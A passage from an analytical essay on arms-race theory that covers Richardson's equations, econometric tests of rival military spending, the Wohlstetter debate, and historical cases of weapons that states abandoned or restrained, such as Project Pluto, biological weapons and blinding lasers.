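Dates like these can rule out particular causes. The 2002 withdrawal did not start a project that began in the 1980s, and Moscow's system did not prompt the first American work on decoys. The dates are much weaker evidence of what the cause was. A government that expects its rival to build a defence and a laboratory that wants to keep its project alive will both begin early and continue after the threat recedes, so the same record fits both the action-reaction and the domestic-structure explanations.

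The treaty years count against the strong version of the technological imperative. Congress closed Safeguard after it was finished. For thirty years neither country built a national defence, although both could have deployed many more interceptors of the kind they already had. But nobody was confident that such a defence would work against a full attack, so forgoing it is weaker evidence of restraint than giving up a weapon everyone agreed was effective.

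A single rivalry also gives researchers nothing to compare it with. They cannot observe the 1970s without the treaty, or a Russia that faced no American interceptors after 2004. To estimate how strongly one side's arms respond to the other's, they need data on many rivalries, or many years of data on one.

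## Arms-race equations and tests against spending data

Most researchers who measure how strongly rivals respond to each other start from a two-equation model that Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, developed between the world wars.

### Richardson's model

Let x be the arms level of one state and y the arms level of its rival. Researchers usually measure both by military spending. Richardson's equations are

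dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a state's arms level is changing. In the first equation, the term ky means that the state arms faster the more arms its rival has, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax represents fatigue, because arms are expensive and the burden grows with the amount a state already has. The last term, g, covers whatever pushes the state to arm regardless of what the rival has, and Richardson had grievances in mind. In the second state's equation, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

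Arms levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which means that

x = (ky + g)/a and y = (lx + h)/b

Substituting the second expression into the first gives

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

If g and h are positive, this level is positive only when ab is greater than kl. The same condition decides whether the two states move towards it. Suppose the second state adds one unit of arms. The first eventually adds k/a units in reply, and the second then answers that reply with kl/ab units. If kl/ab is less than 1, each round is smaller than the one before and the build-up dies down. If it is more than 1, each round is larger and the build-up accelerates. The model is therefore stable when ab > kl, or when fatigue outweighs reaction across the pair. (Formally, gaps from the resting point grow or shrink at rates r that satisfy r² + (a + b)r + (ab − kl) = 0, and both rates are negative only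 if ab > kl.)

Two identical states with a = b = 0.6, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1 form a stable pair, because ab (0.36) exceeds kl (0.25). Since x and y are equal, the first equation simplifies to dx/dt = 1 − 0.1x, and each arsenal settles at 10. If g and h double to 2, each settles at 20. If k and l rise to 0.7 instead, the equation becomes dx/dt = 1 + 0.1x, and both arsenals grow without limit.

With no reaction, each state in the first example would settle at 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Mutual reaction multiplies that level by six. Even with that reaction, both arsenals would shrink to nothing if g were zero, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two terms is the real cause of the arms.

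### Technology in the equations

The term g covers any pressure that does not depend on the rival's weapons, such as territorial ambition, lobbying by contractors, or the discovery that a new weapon has become possible. A strong technological imperative would appear as a large or rising g, and a strong action-reaction process as a large k.

The two are not always easy to separate. Sheikh and Aslam, who studied India and Pakistan, point out that even when neighbours have no particular fear of attack, their defence establishments may press them to match new technology for prestige. A statistician would record that as a reaction to the rival, even though it was not motivated by fear.

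Small errors in estimating k also matter. In the worked example, doubling g doubles arms levels from 10 to 20, but so does raising k from 0.5 to 0.55. A researcher who misjudges k by 10 percent could therefore miss a doubling of the pressure from technology, or infer one that did not happen.

A worse problem arises when the same technical progress affects both states. Suppose neither reacts to the other, so k and l are zero, while new engines and electronics slowly push g and h from 1 to 2 over several decades. Each state's arms level rises from about 1.7 to 3.3, and their graphs nearly coincide. Anyone using one state's spending to predict the other's would find an excellent fit and might conclude that the two were racing.

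The timing of spending helps only a little in telling whether states are reacting to each other or to the same technology. If one state adopts each technology three years after the other, its spending will lag by three years, as it might if it were reacting to its rival. And a government reacting to a forecast of its rival's spending may spend first. The most useful evidence comes from events that affect only one side. If a financial crisis forces one government to cut its forces while technology keeps advancing, and its rival then cuts too, reaction is the better explanation. Such events are rare, and they often also change the political relationship between the two states.

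### Studies of American and Soviet spending

Richardson's model is usually tested against incremental budgeting, a form of the domestic-structure explanation in which officials take last year's budget as given and competition between agencies allows only small increases. Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980), in *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, reviewed earlier attempts to choose between the two. Wagner, Perkins and Taagepera had fitted both models to Richardson's own figures for the years before the Second World War, and the models worked equally well. Charles Ostrom tried both on total American and Soviet defence spending from 1954 to 1975, and neither did much better than a random model. John Lambert looked only at strategic weapons and found a reaction, strongest over two years, but he did not test the incremental model for comparison.

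Kugler and colleagues designed a narrower test, using only spending on offensive strategic forces from 1951 to 1976 and allowing each side up to five years to respond. They assumed that governments fear the rival's whole stock of weapons, not just its latest purchases, so they added up past spending and wrote off a fixed share each year for ageing. The Soviet figures were American estimates of what Soviet weapons would have cost to build in the United States. Kugler and colleagues defended using them on the grounds that American officials relied on the same estimates to set their own budgets, and that Soviet leaders probably did something similar. This defence is fairly good for American reactions but weaker for Soviet ones.

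The strategist Colin Gray cited their article when he argued that the popular picture of a Soviet-American arms race lacked evidence. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (Gray 1982), he accepted that the two countries were military rivals but denied that this put them in an arms race. He also complained that people used the term to imply that the competition was futile and likely to end in war. He thought it possible that polemicists and social scientists looking for a general theory had largely invented arms races.

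### Other rivals

Researchers later turned to regional rivals, whose spending is often easier to compare. In *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005) wrote that attempts to estimate Richardson's model had generally failed. In their own data, Greek and Turkish military spending were cointegrated, meaning the two series kept a stable long-run relation even as each drifted. But the relation was not the one Richardson's equations predict.

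The evidence for an arms race is stronger for India and Pakistan. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, treated the pair as a rare exception in a literature with little success in finding arms races, and called the Cold War evidence ambiguous. Opinions differ even on this pair, and *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) opens by observing that many specifications and data sets had produced little evidence of a clear-cut race between rivals.

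When researchers do find a reaction, it may not last. Dunne and Smith (2007) concluded in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, a review for the *Handbook of Defense Economics*, that theory gives no reason to expect constant reaction terms, and that most empirical work confirms this. In the worked example, if k is 0.4 in a calm decade and 0.7 in a tense one, the states drift towards a level of 5 in the first decade and race without limit in the second. A single estimate for both decades might be 0.55, which implies a slow approach to 20 and so fits neither decade. One remedy is to let the model switch between phases, as researchers have done for Greece and Turkey.

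Another method is to pool data from many countries and estimate how much their spending rises, on average, with that of their neighbours or enemies. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith did this with figures for 1988 to 2003 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Pooling gives the researcher more observations but less information about any one rivalry. In an earlier paper, *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Developing Countries* (2007), they doubted whether "arms race" was even a meaningful term for such data. Dunne and his co-authors later suggested that spending by two hostile states may depend on their whole relationship and on regional events, not only on each other's budgets.

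These studies therefore rarely find a stable, two-way reaction, but that does not prove that governments ignore their rivals. A series from 1951 to 1976 has only 26 annual figures, which is few for estimating a model with several possible delays. *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) lists expectations and changes in the underlying relationship among the problems researchers must solve. A weak reaction term is not evidence for the technological imperative either, because whatever the model fails to explain could come from domestic politics, another enemy or bad data.

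### Wohlstetter's challenge

Albert Wohlstetter objected in *Foreign Policy* in 1974 that arms-race theorists were explaining something that had not happened. They assumed an accelerating competition, he wrote, and then searched for a mechanism that might produce it. He thought that anyone who said two states were racing should at least be able to show that both were rapidly increasing their strategic budgets and forces.

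Wohlstetter's first article took its 51 forecasts of Soviet forces from the Secretary of Defense's annual statements to Congress. Officials used these statements to justify their own programmes. Wohlstetter checked forecasts for dates up to mid-1972.

| Soviet weapon | Number of forecasts | Middle of the forecast range, as an average share of the actual number | Forecasts whose top figure was too high |
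|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 67% | 2 |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 74% | 3 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | 2 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | 2 |

These figures make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the missiles already existed or were under construction when the forecasters made their predictions. Once Wohlstetter removed those missiles, the actual increase was on average three times the middle forecast for ICBMs and twice the middle forecast for submarine missiles. In 1965, when the Soviet Union had roughly 200 ICBMs, McNamara said there was no sign that it wanted a force as large as the American one. Two years later it had 570, and it eventually passed the American total.

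In his second article, on American forces, Wohlstetter found that the strategic budget, in 1974 dollars, fell from over $19 billion in its three peak years between 1956 and 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974. That is an average decline of about 8 per cent a year from 1961. The stockpile's total explosive yield peaked at two and a half times its 1972 level, which was roughly the same as its 1955 level. Soviet strategic spending meanwhile rose steadily, about in line with the Soviet economy. If Washington had been reacting strongly to Moscow, American spending should have risen too.

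Wohlstetter also thought that theorists who imagined an endless spiral had ignored its cost. A 1958 study by the National Planning Association supposed that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then build half a million to destroy those. He noted that half a million missiles would have cost more than the entire annual output of the United States at the prices of the time. In Richardson's terms, fatigue rises steeply as arms take a larger share of the economy, rather than staying constant.

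The budget figures need some caution. A government that buys 200 missiles a year for five years and then only maintains them will spend much less in the sixth year, even though its force is then at its largest. Wohlstetter reported that the number of American offensive missiles and bombers had stayed roughly level for many years while the budget fell. His starting point also matters because it was a peak that followed a rapid build-up during and after the Korean War. Kugler and colleagues added that such a short series might hide a cycle, and that he had no Soviet budget series with which to test for a reaction.

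### The replies

*Foreign Policy* printed three comments beside Wohlstetter's second article, two of them from people broadly on his side. Paul Nitze recalled that Americans had once expected the Soviet Union to deploy some 2,000 long-range missile interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. It deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. The United States had built MIRVs partly to defeat the expected interceptors, and Nitze believed that the prospect of MIRVs had persuaded Moscow not to build them.

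The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had coined the phrase "missile gap", thought the intelligence agencies had been even more complacent than Wohlstetter said. He wanted officials to decide, before they saved money, what risk of national destruction they would accept.

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone were hostile to Wohlstetter's argument. They said that no serious analyst believed the United States "invariably" overestimated Soviet forces, and that Wohlstetter had quoted a sentence containing that word without naming its author. Herbert York had written a similar sentence without the word. Their more serious charge was that Wohlstetter counted missiles and ignored what the missiles could do. In 1970 Melvin Laird, then Secretary of Defense, had warned that Soviet MIRVs might appear by mid-1971, but in 1974 the Soviet Union was still testing them. The forecasts of Soviet accuracy, Soviet interceptors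 and Chinese ICBMs that had justified American MIRVs and missile defences had also been too high. Halperin and Stone also argued that a secret estimate is not the same as the threat that politicians and voters hear about, because officials can release selected facts to make a small threat look large.

Wohlstetter's figures disproved the claim that Americans generally overestimated numbers, but his critics' figures showed that Americans had overestimated several of the capabilities that shaped particular weapons decisions.

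In 1975 Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, argued in "Apes on a Treadmill" that the pursuit of nuclear superiority was pointless, whoever was ahead. He proposed that the United States suspend many of its new programmes and see whether the Soviet Union would do the same. According to his grandson, Paul S. Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, he did not dispute Wohlstetter's scholarship. Wohlstetter had written in his articles that American forces had on the whole improved as budgets fell, and that he favoured reductions by both countries to equal, lower totals, but many readers took the articles as a call to spend more.

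### The 2021 revival

The National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank that published Gray's essay in 1982, set out to update his and Wohlstetter's work in a study of about 200 pages. It supports the modernisation of American nuclear forces. David Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official who led the study, said the institute undertook it partly because critics of modernisation were repeating Cold War arguments. Keith Payne, who co-founded the institute, thanked the Smith Richardson and Scaife Foundations for funding the study.

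Trachtenberg and his co-authors examined cases in which critics had predicted that an American programme would set off an arms race, such as Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative and the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Payne, 2021) records the study's launch, where Trachtenberg said that the critics had been wrong in every case, and also wrong to expect that American restraint would bring Soviet restraint. Payne cited a Soviet general, Nikolai Detinov, who said that the ABM Treaty had freed money for the next generation of Soviet multiple-warhead ICBMs. More than a dozen former American officials interviewed for the study also rejected the critics' account.

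The ABM Treaty is the best of these examples, and some of the others are less convincing. Trachtenberg pointed out that the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 coincided with the Moscow Treaty, which cut strategic warheads. He did not mention there that Russia abandoned START II the day after the withdrawal took effect.

The study's main conclusion is also narrower than it first appears, because in the shorter version the National Institute for Public Policy conceded that American and Soviet programmes had interacted and denied only that the United States had been the "lead cause" of a race. If American programmes were reactions to Soviet ones, as the institute maintains, the reaction term in the American equation is large, and the evidence supports an action-reaction process in which the Soviet Union moved first. Payne took the word order in the title of Gray's 1976 book, *The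 Soviet-American Arms Race*, as a sign that the Soviet Union had led the race, although Gray doubted that there had been one.

### Numbers and quality

Wohlstetter's totals refute the popular belief that new technology kept pushing American strategic budgets upwards in the 1960s. Whether the arsenal grew depends on how it is measured. Between 1958–60 and 1972 the number of offensive warheads rose by about half, while their average yield fell by more than three-quarters. By 1972 the total area that the weapons could destroy had fallen by nearly half from its peak around 1960.

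Wohlstetter drew on the political scientist Samuel Huntington to explain how weapons could improve while budgets shrank. A government that can improve its weapons does not have to build more of them, and a treaty that forbids improvements may encourage it to buy more of the old kind. But technology was also changing the force quickly, and the B-58 bomber, the Snark cruise missile and the Atlas and Titan I ICBMs had all entered and left service by the late 1960s. A falling budget is therefore compatible with the continual modernisation Buzan describes, and it does not rule out pressure from laboratories to replace weapons sooner than strategy required.

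Spending totals hardly reflect missile accuracy. If one side halves the distance by which its warheads typically miss, their number and yield stay the same, but the other side has good reason to fear for its silos. Spending might rise slightly to pay for the better guidance, or fall if planners then bought fewer warheads.

Dunne and Smith admitted that economists had focused on races between similar rivals over the quantity of weapons because those are easier to estimate. They thought that races over quality between unlike opponents, especially governments and armed groups, might matter much more. If an insurgent group learns to destroy armoured vehicles with a cheap bomb, the army may have to replace thousands of them, but comparing the two sides' budgets would reveal almost nothing about the cause.

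## Weapons that were possible but were not built, or were given up

Spending figures provide little information about weapons that governments decided not to buy. These weapons are the hardest test for the strong version of the technological imperative, which predicts that weapons will be deployed if they are possible, regardless of what strategy requires. Seven cases have enough evidence to examine, ranging from an aircraft that never flew on nuclear power to germ weapons that the United States had already made and stored.

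### Reactors for aircraft and missiles

In 1946 the American air force began work on a nuclear-powered bomber. A jet engine heats compressed air, and a reactor can supply that heat in place of burning fuel, which would let an aircraft stay up for days. Engineers ran jet engines on reactor heat in ground tests in Idaho. Between 1955 and 1957 a converted B-36 bomber, powered by its ordinary engines, made 47 flights with a working reactor on board. The main obstacle was the weight of the shielding needed to protect the crew from the reactor. A crash could also have scattered radioactive material.

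In December 1958 an American trade magazine reported that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear-powered bomber. The report was false, but it gave the American project's supporters in Congress a new argument. President Kennedy cancelled the aircraft in March 1961, telling Congress that after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion a militarily useful version was still remote. In a 1968 article reproduced in The Saturday Evening Post's *50 Years Ago*, Lapp put the spending at $1.5 billion and called it "a complete loss".

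The aircraft is a weak counterexample, since a defender of the strong version can fairly say that it was never feasible. It fits the moderate version better, because political support kept work on an unpromising machine going for about 15 years.

Project Pluto was an American program to build a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which would have had no crew to shield from the reactor. The Livermore laboratory designed the reactor for a ramjet. The missile's speed would force air through the hot core and out of the back. The missile would have flown low at about three times the speed of sound, dropping hydrogen bombs along its route. In May 1964 the reactor ran at full power for about five minutes on a test stand in Nevada. The Pentagon cancelled the project that July.

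The reactor had worked, but ICBMs had made the missile redundant. Hundreds of them were already in service and could reach the same targets in about half an hour. The unshielded reactor would also have irradiated people under its path, including allies, and nobody had found a safe place for a test flight. Officials also worried that the Soviet Union might build a similar missile in reply. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, groups nuclear ramjets with other projects that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. Risk did matter in this case, but no treaty covered such missiles in 1964.

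Russia later took up the idea. The weapons President Putin announced in March 2018 included Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. In August 2019 an explosion that American officials linked to the missile killed five Russian nuclear specialists. In October 2025 the Russian military reported a test flight of 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, and Putin ordered preparations to put the missile into service. Those figures imply a speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly that of an airliner.

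Putin presented the missile as a way around American missile defences, but Russia's existing ICBMs could already overwhelm them. American restraint had lasted for six decades without constraining other countries, and the weapon Russia revived has no clearer purpose than the one the Pentagon turned down. Of the seven cases, this one best supports the strong version.

### Bombs too large to be useful

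On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a hydrogen bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested. Its designers had reduced the yield from a possible 100 megatons. The bomb weighed about 27 tonnes, and only a specially modified bomber could carry it. Maas mentions Teller's earlier plans for a 10-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built.

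After 1961, nobody doubted that 50-megaton bombs were feasible, but they wasted explosive power. The devastated area grows more slowly than the yield, so one 50-megaton bomb devastates only about 13.6 times the area of a one-megaton bomb, while fifty separate one-megaton bombs devastate 50 times the area. More accurate missiles gave planners even less reason to want a giant bomb. The 1963 test ban then prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The largest underground test by any country was about 5 megatons.

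No state put a 50-megaton bomb into regular service, though both superpowers deployed weapons of roughly 20 to 25 megatons. This contradicts the strong version of the claim, because the bomb was a proven weapon and neither of the two countries that could have built it added it to its arsenal. The main reason was that planners had better ways to destroy the same targets.

### Making rain over Laos

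In 1955 von Neumann feared climatic warfare, which the United States later tried in a modest form. Researchers had found in the 1940s that particles such as silver iodide could make some clouds release rain. From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft flew more than 2,600 missions to seed clouds over Laos and neighbouring areas. The missions were meant to lengthen the monsoon and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes, but nobody established how much extra rain fell.

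Leitenberg made weather modification one of his four case studies of weapons development. In *A Brief Summary and Questions of Arms Control*, he groups it with several other improvised wartime programmes, including the use of herbicides. These programmes came mainly from organisations outside the uniformed services, such as the CIA and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and officials rushed them into use after little review. Leitenberg wrote that all of them were operational failures, political and diplomatic disasters, or both, and that it took presidential orders to curtail them.

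The disclosure led almost at once to negotiations. A 1977 convention bans the hostile use of environmental modification with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. It permits research, and seeding the clouds over one road might fall below its threshold. The flights had stopped five years before the convention, which counts against Maas's claim that treaties ended the Vietnam-era programmes. Leitenberg's sequence, in which the treaty came after the programme had embarrassed the United States, fits the dates better. No state has openly used the weather as a weapon since, but this is weak evidence of restraint because nobody can show that the weapon works.

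### Biological weapons and the Soviet deception

The American biological programme had gone much further. It had research laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and a stockpile. Trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that a cloud of germs could cover a very large area. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the stockpile destroyed.

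Nixon's advisers had concluded that biological weapons acted too slowly and depended too much on the wind to be of much use in battle. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so it had little to gain from a cheap weapon of mass destruction and much to lose if poorer countries acquired one. Public opinion also contributed to the decision to give them up, after a nerve gas accident apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968.

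The United States closed and converted the two sites in the early and mid-1970s, which Leitenberg treats as a rare example of a military research complex turned to other work. In his study of the programme, he also explains why such a change is hard for outsiders to check. He tried to separate basic from applied research, civil from military, and offensive from defensive. A laboratory that grows a germ to test a vaccine needs much of the same knowledge as one that grows it to spread it.

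The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme, using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the true cause until 1992. The American government still accuses Russia of maintaining an offensive programme.

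Biological weapons therefore provide evidence for both sides of the argument. The United States gave them up without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and appears to have kept to that decision for more than half a century. The Soviet Union used the opportunity to cheat on a huge scale. Because the strong version requires only that some state deploy a feasible weapon, the Soviet programme satisfies it despite the American decision.

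### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies could build lasers that would permanently blind a soldier at a distance. A Chinese company offered one for sale in 1995, and the US Army had a portable system close to production. That October the Pentagon cancelled the system, and governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The Red Cross and other humanitarian organisations had campaigned for the ban.

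Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call the ban on blinding lasers one of the most successful to date. They admit that it is not obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed, but give two reasons for the ban's success. The injury seemed especially horrible, and armies gave up little because the ban allows "dazzlers", lasers that blind an enemy only for a short time. The ban's wording also focuses on the weapon's intended effect, so a new type of laser does not make it obsolete.

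The ban has lasted more than 30 years. It came when governments had working devices but had not yet built training, budgets and careers around them. Scharre and Lamberth observe that a weapon at this stage has fewer defenders inside an armed service.

### Weapons against satellites

Leitenberg dates the first American proposals for anti-satellite weapons to 1958–62, when the air force wanted elaborate systems in orbit, some of them with crews. Senior air force officers disagreed about the crewed systems, and nearly all the senior civilians in the Pentagon opposed the programme. The government secretly bought a cheaper substitute, ground-launched missiles with nuclear warheads, and concealed the tests to avoid endangering its own reconnaissance satellites. The missiles had little military use because a nuclear explosion in space damages friendly satellites as well as hostile ones. The United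 States retired them in 1975.

After the United States cancelled its larger projects, the Soviet Union continued to work on a satellite that would approach its target and explode. American engineers also continued at a low level, mostly with money for missile defence, and developed a device that could home in on a satellite and hit it. This device became the basis of a new programme in the late 1970s. Harold Brown, who had helped to cancel the most extravagant projects in 1962, was by then Secretary of Defense and took part in the decisions to go ahead.

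Leitenberg says arms control affected development in three of his four cases (anti-satellite weapons, weather modification and biological weapons) but not in the fourth, MIRV. For anti-satellite weapons, though, he calls the effect of talks in 1962 and 1968 ambiguous and perhaps inconsequential, and says any restraint they brought had disappeared within 15 to 20 years. Talks from 1977 to 1979 produced nothing. The count is therefore closer to two of four, and in one of those two the treaty came after the weapon's use had ended.

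In 1985, an American fighter aircraft destroyed a satellite with a missile. Congress then restricted further tests, and the Pentagon ended the programme in 1988. The Soviet Union had already announced that it would stop testing. Scharre and Lamberth call this tacit restraint, because no agreement required it. China ended the lull in 2007 by destroying one of its own satellites. The United States, India and Russia later did the same.

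Destructive tests of anti-satellite weapons create debris that threatens every country's satellites, including those of the country that conducts the test. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests with missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. The promise still allows it to keep such missiles, jam satellites and test weapons that do not destroy their targets.

| Weapon | How far it got | Who stopped it, and why | What followed |
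|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Engines ran on the ground; a reactor flew as cargo | Kennedy, 1961: cost, weight and danger | No state has put one into service |
| Nuclear-powered cruise missile | Full-power reactor test, 1964 | Pentagon, 1964: ICBMs did the job better, and test flights were too dangerous | Russia reversed the restraint with Burevestnik |
| Bombs of 50 megatons or more | One test, 1961 | Planners in both countries: low military value; test ban, 1963 | Restraint held |
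| Weather modification | Use in war, 1967–72 | US government: exposure and doubtful results; convention, 1977 | Restraint appears to have held |
| Biological weapons | American stockpile and production plant | Nixon, 1969: low value beside nuclear weapons, fear of spread, revulsion; convention, 1972 | The United States kept to it; the Soviet Union evaded it |
| Blinding lasers | Working devices, one offered for sale | Pentagon and treaty negotiators, 1995: revulsion, with dazzlers as a substitute | Restraint has largely held |
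| Anti-satellite weapons | Deployment and tests by both superpowers | Officials and Congress: cost, low value, risk to their own satellites | Several states resumed testing |

### Why some limits last

Low military value is the most common motive in these decisions, though it doesn't explain all of them. Scharre and Lamberth reach a similar result from a much longer list of bans and treaties, going back to ancient rules against poison. They first ask whether states want a limit, which depends on how useful a weapon is and how horrible it seems. They then ask whether the limit is practicable, which requires that states know exactly what it forbids, can obey it in war, and can see whether others are obeying it. A limit also has a better chance of working when fewer countries have to agree to it.

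A limit can fail even when states want it, as the rules on submarine warfare did. Before the First World War, maritime law required a warship to warn a merchant vessel before sinking it and to see the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew. Germany obeyed the rule at first, but the rule collapsed after Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on submarines, and Germany began to sink ships without warning. Governments restated the rule between the wars, but hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

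A total ban would have been easier to obey than a rule about how to attack. The ban on poison gas worked better for this reason, although Scharre and Lamberth attribute restraint during war less to the law than to fear of retaliation. They point out that Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could respond with gas.

Biological weapons do not fit this explanation well. Nixon renounced them before the Soviet Union had promised to do the same, and the United States did not rebuild its stockpile when it later suspected the Soviets of cheating. It could hold back because it relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Restraint over one weapon can thus depend on having a more destructive one, and a state without nuclear weapons might not make the same choice.

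The lack of inspections in the 1972 convention reflects a wider problem with monitoring. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is so rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it exposes the state's other secrets. Scharre and Lamberth report that this problem led to a dispute over the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. The Soviet Union wanted inspectors to have access to every installation there. The United States refused because the inspectors would also have seen its submarine surveillance equipment.

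### Longer lists of abandoned technologies

Seven cases cannot show how often states hold back. Maas has tried to widen the search, and says in a comment that his list holds about 160 candidates, many of which need further investigation. The candidates in his essay include radiological weapons that would have spread "death dust", an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. The last group includes South Africa, which built six atomic bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

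Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict, and often better than people expected at the time. He warns against assuming that a government dropped a weapon only because it would not have worked. In some cases the available evidence points instead to treaty commitments, public pressure or worries about risk. In others the cause was infighting or political upheaval, which treaty negotiators could not reproduce.

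His list needs sorting before anyone can calculate a rate from it. The decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century, for example, is weak evidence of restraint because they lost to a better technology. He says buyers found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to tour, but petrol cars could also travel further between stops, which gave buyers a practical reason to prefer them.

AI Impacts, a research organisation, uses a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone could have gained substantially from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. By that standard, Project Pluto hardly qualifies, because the Pentagon had a better weapon. Restraint out of fear of retaliation would not qualify either. The American renunciation of biological weapons qualifies only partly, because Nixon's advisers were thinking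 mainly about American security.

AI Impacts' project has not yet studied any weapons in detail, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists them only as plausible cases. Its three finished studies are all civilian, covering nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from them in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). He thinks social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Scientists have particular influence early on. Climate researchers treated work on geoengineering as taboo for years, until the editor of a leading journal broke with that view. Within two years, the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold.

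Korzekwa's own main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. Cooling the climate might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but no company could collect that money. Weapons are different because the state that pays for one expects to gain the advantage. Norms against weapons also have to restrain work in secret laboratories, and Korzekwa gives the Soviet biological weapons programme as his best example of a government that ignored a norm because it thought it could get away with it.

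### How weapons knowledge can be lost

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that designers rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't fully write down. If design work stops and the last experienced designers retire without training successors, that knowledge is lost. A later government would have documents and the laws of physics, but it would partly have to reinvent the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi were disputing the common argument that restraint only postpones a weapon because nobody can uninvent it.

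The history of nuclear weapons partly supports the view that knowing how a weapon works is not enough to build it quickly, and that the ability to make it can be lost. Soviet scientists had spies' reports on the American plutonium bomb but still needed four years after Hiroshima to test a copy. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos during the war needed until 1952 to test a bomb. In the 2000s, the United States found that it could no longer make a secret warhead material called Fogbank, because its factories had kept few records and almost everyone who knew the process had left. Recovering the method took years.

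A bomb design on paper, however, is fairly easy to recover, while a working weapon takes longer. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts an American experiment from the 1960s. Livermore asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design a bomb from public information alone, and they succeeded. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because they did not have to produce plutonium, machine the parts or make the device work, and much of the tacit knowledge lies in those tasks. The Americans did recover Fogbank, but they knew that the material had once existed and what it was for.

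In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats a nuclear arsenal as a network of materials, skills and institutions that a state could take apart. On this view, a state that wants its restraint to last should close the laboratories as well as destroy the weapons, as the United States largely did with its offensive biological programme. In the anti-satellite programme, by contrast, low-level research continued and kept the option open until a later administration took it up.

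### Which cases survive the objections

The most common objection to these examples is that the weapons were of little use. Leitenberg cautioned that, apart from MIRV, his cases were not typical of the "tanks, planes, ships, missiles" that armed forces depend on and replace generation after generation. He also quoted a finding, from a study of the 1972 strategic arms agreements, that many of their technical limits ruled out evasions that neither side wanted anyway.

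This objection does not support the strong version of the claim. If governments drop weapons because they have no use for them, their decisions depend on strategy, whereas the claim says they depend on technology. The 50-megaton bomb is a counterexample for this reason. The objection is much stronger against the inference from these cases that states will also give up weapons they find valuable.

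States have sometimes refrained from using weapons that have military value. Expanding bullets do more damage inside the body than ordinary bullets, and police forces prefer them because they stop an attacker more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Armies have mostly not used them in war since a ban in 1899. Scharre and Lamberth argue that chemical weapons also have some military value, because they force enemy soldiers to fight in masks that restrict their breathing and vision. Most states have still refrained from using them. But neither weapon is likely to decide a war between major powers, and Scharre and Lamberth find that military value remains the most important influence on whether states want to limit a weapon.

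Delay is a more serious problem. Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that some state revives an abandoned weapon. The chance of no revival is about 55 per cent after 30 years and 30 per cent after 60. Even a weapon that will eventually return is therefore more likely than not to stay abandoned for 30 years. Nuclear-powered cruise missiles and anti-satellite weapons both came back after long pauses, so neither is good evidence of permanent restraint. Yet a claim that allows any length of delay can never be proved wrong, and a pause of several decades may matter a great deal to the people living through it.

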